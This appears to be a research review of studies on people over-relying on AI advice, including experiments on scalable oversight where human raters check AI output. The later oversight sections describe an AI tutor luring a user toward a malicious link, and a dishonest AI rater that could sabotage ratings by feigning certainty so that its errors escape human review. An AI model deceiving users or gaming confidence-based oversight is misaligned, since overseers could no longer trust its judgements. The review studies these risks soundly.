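In the first experiment, people who had a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without one. If people used a better or worse chatbot in the same way, it would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

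Checking every answer also takes time. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a person needs three minutes to check an answer and catches half the mistakes. Checking 100 answers would take five hours and catch two or three mistakes, which would be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia.

People who defer less don't necessarily have better judgement. In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI than those who didn't, and did worse on nearly every measure. Some of them would have benefited from deferring more.

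People may also overestimate how much time and effort they save by using AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) included easy tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People said they would use AI for 20% of the easy tasks, but actual use was 38%. Across all tasks, predicted use was 33% and actual use was 47%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

The rise in confidence is a more serious problem than deferring to the AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after every answer, and their ratings were about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. People can check an AI's answer later if it becomes more important, but they are less likely to do so if they think they worked it out themselves or feel sure of it for no good reason.

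### Higher scores and inflated estimates

People can also misjudge their performance when the AI does help them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the LSAT. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. The researchers compared their scores with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI for an earlier study.

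| | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 9.5 |
| People with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| People's estimate of their score with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| People's estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |
| People's estimate of their own score without AI | 11.6 |

ChatGPT appears to have raised people's scores by about 3.5 problems, but they still overestimated those scores by about 3.5. Before they started, they already expected nearly 16 correct answers, so the experience of working with ChatGPT can't explain most of the error.

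Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four problems, more than they overestimated their own. Someone who believed ChatGPT would get nearly 18 right and copied all its answers would expect to score nearly 18 too. Much of what looks like overconfidence in people's own reasoning may therefore come from overestimating the AI. If so, telling people how often the AI is right on such problems could help more than telling them to be modest.

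Participants also found it hard to tell which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (r = 0.21).

Without AI, low scorers on this test usually overestimate themselves much more than high scorers do, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the raw figures, the lowest-scoring group with ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems, and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7. Some of this gap would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging their own performance, because when people's guesses are noisy and generally too high, low scorers tend to be furthest off. When Fernandes and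 colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this, the effect disappeared in the group with AI.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that the change happens because a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so people can no longer judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce.

The first study had no control group of its own, and the people in the earlier sample may have differed in other ways. A second study, with 452 participants, included a group without AI and paid people for accurate self-assessment. The researchers report the same pattern.

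### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

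In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One of these versions also showed a confidence rating when the AI was unsure. In the forcing versions, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. The table combines the results for each type.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
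| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best ingredient and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best ingredient and replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance when people chose an ingredient, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the meals. If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they probably did worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the table suggests that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the lack of an overall gain.

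Forcing would therefore be most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. Those who trusted or liked a version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so users' ratings are a poor guide for designers here too.

The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But when answers were scored only on the choice of ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount.

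*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier evidence that too much disruption can add mental load and make people perform worse. Asking people for a first answer can also work in ways designers didn't intend. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, cite studies in which it may have improved results because people followed more advice overall, including wrong advice.

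### Adapting explanations and pauses to trust

Interrupting everyone may be wasteful if only some people need it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore changed what the AI showed according to how much each person trusted it at the time. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions.

Participants answered each of 30 problems twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their rating after one problem predicted how they responded to the AI on the next. When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these disagreements, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low,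 compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers showed people reasons why the AI's answer might be right if their trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong if their trust was above 8. They defined inappropriate reliance as the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

| Explanation | Change in inappropriate reliance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | −9% to −38% | +10% to +19% |
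| Reasons against the answer, when trust was high | −19% to −36% | +8% to +20% |

These ranges cover science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident one, and the medical task. They include only moments when trust was low or high and the person had initially disagreed with the AI. Across all disagreements, the improvements were smaller. The exact size of the improvements is uncertain because each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and the explanations may have changed who later reported low or high trust, so the moments compared may have come from somewhat different people.

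The doctors became less accurate when they always saw reasons for the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations lose trust in all of them. Reasons against the answer also helped less when people saw them every time.

Pauses had mixed results. Making people wait ten seconds before their final choice reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers instead showed a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, and a real product that used one like it would be deceiving its users.

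The method also has practical drawbacks. People had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw reasons for an answer, and they rated their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates weren't accurate enough. They report that the method worked with a real language model as well as a simulated adviser.

Giving doubtful users more reasons to agree carries a further risk. The supporting explanations accompanied wrong answers as well as right ones, so they could lead people to drop justified doubts. In these experiments, the AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, and people could see from the correct answers how accurate it was. With a less accurate AI, or without that feedback, low trust might be appropriate.

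### Training people to judge their own confidence

Another approach is to teach people how reliable their own judgement is. Cau and Spano asked people to predict others' incomes and rate their confidence, then told them whether each prediction was right. In their first study, 91% of the 128 participants were overconfident and fewer than 1% were underconfident.

In the second study, 159 people made 20 predictions and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then made 20 more predictions either alone, with AI advice shown after their initial answer, or with AI help that varied according to their calibration.

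People who continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated after learning about their own confidence. Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy compared with no AI, but only the first kind improved calibration. Cau and Spano attribute the improvements to people moving their answers and confidence ratings towards the AI's without critically assessing its advice.

This kind of improvement depends on the AI's confidence ratings being accurate. A person who copied the ratings of an overconfident AI would become overconfident too. In the dot-colour experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned within 50 trials how much to discount such an AI. Learning to correct one's own confidence may be harder, or 20 predictions may have been too few. The result also comes from only one task, income prediction, so it doesn't show that self-assessment training can't work.

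### Showing the evidence for each claim

People may need better evidence about the AI's answer more than better judgement of themselves. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that breaks a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches them with evidence from the papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows points in the papers that the answer leaves out.

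Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one editing task and a version with ordinary source citations for another. In each task, they asked a language model questions about papers and then edited a text it had written. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the model and their confidence in the edited text. The team measured reliance by how much of the model's text the participants had changed.

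PaperTrail lowered trust, but it did not detectably affect how much people changed the model's text or how confident they were in the result. Participants liked the idea of seeing the evidence, but they found the interface cluttered and had little time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model's text to avoid demanding work. So someone can trust an AI less and still use its output, as Ben did with his receipts.

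However, the amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance. People may check a good paragraph carefully and leave it unchanged, or reword a bad one without correcting its mistakes. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a small change in behaviour. Planting known errors in the text would show more directly whether the display helps people find and correct them, and whether the benefit is worth the extra time.

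## Experiments on people checking AI output

Raters who help train AI systems, like the researchers who used PaperTrail, have to judge what a model has written. As models produce longer and more difficult work, raters find it harder to tell good output from output that only looks good. One response is to use AI to help raters, which researchers call scalable or amplified oversight. Some prefer "amplified" because "scalable" could also mean checking a large number of outputs.

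In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two approaches to fact-checking. They divided the work between human raters and an AI rater, and they gave the human raters different kinds of help.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. The raters being tested were online participants without special training in fact-checking.

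The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so a split of 20 to 10 meant 67% confidence.

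The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict of several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because those sentences made up just 15% of the total. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so this method might do slightly worse on new ones.

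### Evidence, verdicts and debate

The AI did worse than people on those 280 sentences, so its help could easily have lowered their performance. To test this, the researchers compared ten groups averaging 72 raters each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. In the debate version, raters saw two complete outputs, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and one with the case against.

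The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
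| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations had no verdict to copy. The AI helped them less when it was right, but its mistakes didn't make their performance worse. The quotations may even have been accurate and useful in cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

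The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences. The full output raised raters' accuracy by 15 points on those and lowered it by 16 on the rest, for a net gain of 2.5. The quotations raised accuracy a little on both, for a net gain of 6. If raters reacted the same way elsewhere, showing them the full output would be the best choice only when the AI was right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, the quotations would help more, and above it, accepting the AI's verdict without a human rater would be more accurate.

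Debate neither helped nor hurt, and raters may have ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as in any other version, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version of debate might help.

The evidence that quotations help isn't conclusive. The improvement over working alone had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of help to compare, one such result could be luck. In a follow-up with 264 raters, again with quotations, majority verdicts on the 280 sentences were right more often, 84.5% of the time, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. However, the researchers compared this with the unassisted ratings from the first experiment, and many of the raters had practised since then.

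Practice changed the results a lot. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% accuracy on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence rating now made raters less accurate. Dividing the work according to the AI's confidence still helped, with 90.3% accuracy overall. A developer who tested an assistant on new raters and kept it for a year could end up with a worse system than if they had used no assistant.

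Even raters who could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right did much worse when the AI showed them a wrong verdict with its reasoning.

### Checking an answer one already believes

Raters often know the AI's answer before they start checking it, and they know that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this distorts their judgement through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

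In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a reason to doubt this encouraging result. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which works only as long as they know things the model doesn't.

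The first of their two studies therefore used questions few participants could answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they gave a first answer, discussed it with an early version of GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

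Half the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would make people less inclined to go along with the model.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but the model alone had scored 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the arguments had increased the improvement. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and people who had read them were more often right when the model was wrong. That last comparison wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs repeating, but it agrees with the small improvement that Palod and colleagues saw when they showed people arguments for and against an answer.

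Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, about a fifth of the 192, people exposed the model's mistake by questioning it, either catching contradictions in its replies or piecing the answer together by asking in different ways. People would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model, or in one that was deliberately hiding something.

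The second study gave people much more time and let them check GPT-4's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without chatbots. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

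| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research list | 73% |
| People with no AI (10 people) | 73% |

The research list didn't help, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a layperson. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. There was no such difference among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 per correct answer, for up to 45 answers, and had somewhat different instructions.

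After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's argument. This is plausible, but the wrong answers may also have been ones that a web search seems to support. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare these participants' changes in belief with those of people who research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

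The ten people without AI are too few for that, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Finding good checkers could matter more than deciding what to show them.

### How many mistakes people could correct

Fact-checking might suit this approach unusually well, so *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested it on a wider range of questions, covering long texts, science, puzzles, factual searches, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The study used GPT-5-mini as the AI and collected answers from 420 people.

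On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between the two by confidence were right 69.3% of the time. That gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to rule out luck.

The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, which limits what any such rule could achieve. The table shows what this means for 1,000 questions, assuming the 8.9% and the accuracy figures cover the same questions.

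| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 410 | 89 | 499 |
| People wrong | 279 | 222 | 501 |
| Total | 689 | 311 | 1,000 |

A perfect rule would use the people's answer on the 89 questions that only they got right and the AI's answer on all the others. It would score 689 + 89 = 778. No rule for choosing between the two answers can do better, because both are wrong on the other 222. The general formula is

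highest possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of questions that only the people get right

The rules that Xu and colleagues tested scored about 693, gaining only 4 of the 89 available points. Improving on the AI's score is hard because there were 279 questions that only the AI got right. Replacing its answers on 100 randomly chosen questions would correct about 9 mistakes and introduce about 28. To break even, a rule must be about three times as likely to select any given one of the 89 questions where replacement would correct a mistake as any given one of the 279.

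Even the 778 is probably too optimistic, because some people will have guessed correctly and no rule can predict which guesses will be lucky. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right on about half the questions an AI got wrong, so the formula would give a high ceiling even for random answers.

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence also did not predict which of its answers were wrong. All 39 measures of confidence that the researchers tried had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. This is the main difference from the fact-checking study, where the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well.

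Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17 points. Accuracy rose by 5 points on questions it got wrong, which could have been chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

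In the other, the AI broke a question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and left the rest to a person. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on every deception task. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The AI assistant turned this into ten small questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, so nobody got to consider whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

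The researchers let participants use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the "people alone" scores may include some from people who had asked a chatbot.

### Safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of judgement needed to oversee AI. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI had lied, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. They compared the most common answer among three raters with the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

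People did much better relative to the AI here. They were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would score 78.0%.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI did badly, and left out several tests that a model could already pass more than 95% of the time. The 12.7% therefore doesn't measure how often people could correct an AI in ordinary use, and people may not have had more room to contribute than the 8.9% in the earlier study suggests.

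People were a more useful partner for an AI model than a second model was, even though they were slightly less accurate. Their mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.60). On the test questions, a perfect rule for combining answers could reach 78% or 79% accuracy with people and one of the models, and 75% with the two models.

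The tested rules again achieved very little of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Across all the test questions, the largest gain over the AI alone was 1.3 points, which came from combining Gemini with people who had its help. Those people did slightly better without the rule.

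Help from the AI also made people less useful as a check on it. One group chose from three possible answers by Sonnet, shown in random order without confidence ratings. Another group worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini, many of which Gemini had already answered.

| | No help | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
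| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, although Gemini's help looks mildly useful if judged only by overall accuracy. In the formula above, the highest possible accuracy falls from 78.0% to about 72% for Sonnet and from 76.6% to about 71% for Gemini.

The researchers studied the groups separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two of the eight sets of questions. On one of those two sets, people with Sonnet's suggestions scored 26 points lower than people without help. This result is stronger evidence about that assistant than about assistance in general. Neither kind of help resembled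 the bare quotations that had worked for Jain and colleagues, and nobody has yet tested such quotations on safety tasks.

The study does show more clearly which mistakes people can correct. Among simple instructions to a household robot, people rightly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. Some of this difference is due to people's greater caution, because they also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. Across all these disagreements, people were right 49 times and Sonnet 17 times. In another task, where an AI reported on its share trading, Sonnet wrongly accused the AI of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake twice.

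Confidence doesn't reveal mistakes like these, because the AI makes them consistently. On 39 of the unsafe robot instructions, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed on the wrong verdict, so the rule never used the human's correct verdict. Several very different rules missed 59% of the available human corrections in the robot and deception tasks, but only 3% or 4% in the others.

### Whether people still add anything

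Outside fact-checking, combining human raters with an AI added almost nothing, and the raters often copied the AI's mistakes when they had its help. Stronger models will probably leave them fewer mistakes to correct. Human raters may therefore be hardly worth paying for, but these were mostly lay people paid by the hour, and experts might do better on the scientific and legal questions.

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some matter more than others in training. An AI rater's occasional random mistakes partly cancel out, but if it always accepts a certain kind of unsafe plan, training will reward the model for producing such plans. A person who notices the pattern can do far more good than you would expect from a 0.4-point gain in average accuracy, because developers can then send all such cases to people or correct the AI rater. This is a good argument for having people look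 for patterns of error, but a weaker one for having them rate thousands of separate items.

Jain and colleagues add that people have to stay involved because the goal is to follow human values, and people are right by definition about what they want. This holds for someone's own preferences, but a rater is usually judging on behalf of others. When Shi and colleagues asked which of two replies a user had preferred, human raters agreed with the user 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. These results don't suggest that being human is enough to judge what another person wants, though the raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which may have mattered.

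Their other argument is that an advanced AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings. None of the four studies tested an AI rater that was trying to do this. People weren't especially good at catching other AIs with hidden aims, either. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right 42% of the time on transcripts in which an agent might be secretly carrying out a harmful task, compared with 58% for the AI. The reason to keep people involved is that a dishonest AI rater could be very accurate except on the cases that mattered. It could also claim to be certain about those cases, so a rule based on its confidence would never send them to a person.

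Developers who worry about this would have to choose some cases for human checking in another way, such as at random. Checking those cases would take a lot of work. Suppose an AI rater is wrong on 10 of 500 randomly chosen cases, and people check them as accurately as the unassisted raters checked Sonnet. They would correctly disagree with the AI on about 4 of the 10 and wrongly disagree on about 116 of the other 490. Someone with more time or expertise would then have to review about 120 disagreements to find those 4 mistakes.

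## Field experiments, conversation records and surveys

Raters like these know that their task is to judge the AI. People who use AI at work are usually trying to finish something else, with a deadline to meet and a reputation to protect, and they have habits that a one-hour experiment can't reproduce. Field experiments, conversation records and surveys get closer to these conditions, but researchers lose some control over what people do and often have no record of whether the AI was right. Without that record, they can't tell overreliance from sensible reliance.

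In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers in 66 firms and gave a randomly selected group an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. This effect is hard to measure in a laboratory because it depends on what people do with a tool after the novelty has worn off. But the hours saved don't show whether workers sent out mistakes that the AI had made.

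### How users reply to a chatbot's answers

Conversation records show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with the users' consent.

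A language model read each pair, with some of the conversation before it, and sorted the user's message into one of four categories:

- Checking: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.
- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- Not qualifying: the chatbot had said nothing that could be checked, or the reply was unrelated or too ambiguous.

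About three-quarters of the pairs fell into the first three categories. Among these, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest. One person reviewed 200 messages the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true share could be higher.

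The researchers then looked for features of the answers that tended to come before each kind of reply, adjusting for topic, answer length and other differences. In the table, 1.10 means that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the feature was present. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 100 when the feature was present.

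| Feature of the chatbot's answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggests checking | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refuses a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Only uncertainty was associated detectably more with users checking an answer than with challenging it, and the difference was small. The difference was larger in conversations about technical problems, where hedged answers received slightly more checks and fewer challenges than other answers. A user whose program won't run may take "this might be the cause" as an invitation to ask how to find out.

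These figures don't show that hedges or links make people check. Chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, which people might have checked anyway, and a user who gets a link may have asked for one because they already had doubts. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which answers to hedge. The real conversations also give some evidence that wording matters little among the many things that affect a user's reaction. A statistical model using only features of the answers predicted that reaction with an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. One using the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59.

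Users also seldom had much to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that counted these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small test, so the true share may be nearer 21%. The records may also be missing some links that appeared on users' screens. In the Perplexity records, which come from a search engine that answers in sentences, 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached.

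Users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers on average, but this was concentrated in certain conversations, and few were close to the average. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers in the tenth with the most questioning. Such conversations were more than twice as common when the user began with a technical problem as when they began with a writing task.

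### Why silence is not proof of trust

A user who continues without comment may believe the answer, or may have looked it up in another window. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches outside the chat. If a user looks something up and finds that the chatbot was right, they will probably just continue, and Biswas and Lin count them as accepting the answer. If the chatbot was wrong, the user may come back with a correction, which counts as challenging.

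Users who never replied are missing from the data. Some may have got what they needed, and others may have given up on the chatbot. Some users who did reply will have continued the conversation without caring whether the answer was correct, for instance because they only wanted ideas for a birthday party.

A challenge also does not necessarily show good judgement, because the researchers did not establish which answers were right. A user who "corrected" the chatbot may have been wrong. A rate of 28.7% could be far too low if most of the accepted answers contained mistakes, or higher than necessary if almost none did.

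The two collections also gave opposite results for visible reasoning traces. Answers with traces drew relatively more challenges than other answers did in ShareChat, but relatively more checks in WildChat. The collections differ in their users, their models and how they stored the traces, so a finding from one set of conversations may not hold for another.

### Copying, pasting and editing

To learn which habits go with overreliance, researchers need to know which of the AI's statements are false. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore planted plausible mistakes in a chatbot's answers. Their study was a controlled experiment, but it recorded the kind of behaviour a company could observe in its own product.

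The 77 participants used their own computers to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers scored overreliance by how much the planted mistakes influenced the finished work, then grouped similar stretches of activity and compared them with these scores.

People who relied too much on the chatbot often started without reading the task carefully. They copied whole sections, edited them little and kept going back to the chatbot. Those who relied on it less read the task first, worked more independently after checking an answer, and often changed what they pasted.

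Some of the overreliant participants hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions about a false statement before accepting it. In a conversation record, such questions could look like healthy checking. Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a weak test, although participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues sometimes exposed mistakes by questioning the model.

People may check a passage before they paste it, so copying and pasting alone doesn't show overreliance. The researchers also told people to use the chatbot and set time limits that were hard to meet without it, so the experiment itself pushed people towards it. A product that interrupted users whenever they pasted a long passage would annoy many careful ones. Liu and colleagues hope that software will eventually be able to use combinations of these habits to step in only when someone seems to be accepting too much.

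### Three months with patent lawyers

A study lasting an hour or two can't show how regular use of AI affects people's skills. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) and Park's Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), also describe the experiment.

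The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers an AI writing assistant for their daily work, while the other 43 worked without generative AI. After about 10 days and again after about 90, everyone drafted part of a patent for a fictional case, and the first group could use the assistant. At 90 days, everyone also did a redlining task, marking up a faulty patent draft, with no AI allowed. Patent attorneys at another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

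The researchers tested lawyers who had formed their habits in real work, but gave them standard tasks so that differences between clients and inventions could not distort the comparison.

The assistant improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days. The gain came mainly from fewer weak drafts, and it looked larger for junior lawyers (less than seven years' experience) than for senior ones. On the redlining task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but fewer of them had middling scores and more had poor or good ones.

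Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". There is too little data to support either claim firmly. The difference between juniors' and seniors' gains in drafting was not statistically significant. Only 24 juniors completed the redlining, 17 who had used the assistant and 7 who had not, so the difference between their averages has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Even the seniors' gain has a margin of error of about 0.5 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment.

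It is also unclear what the seniors had learned. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, describes the result as stronger judgement. However, an AI had generated the draft that the lawyers marked up, so seniors who had spent three months correcting an AI's drafts may have become good at spotting the faults typical of AI writing, a useful but narrower skill. Comparing how they redline AI-written and human-written drafts would help to separate the two explanations.

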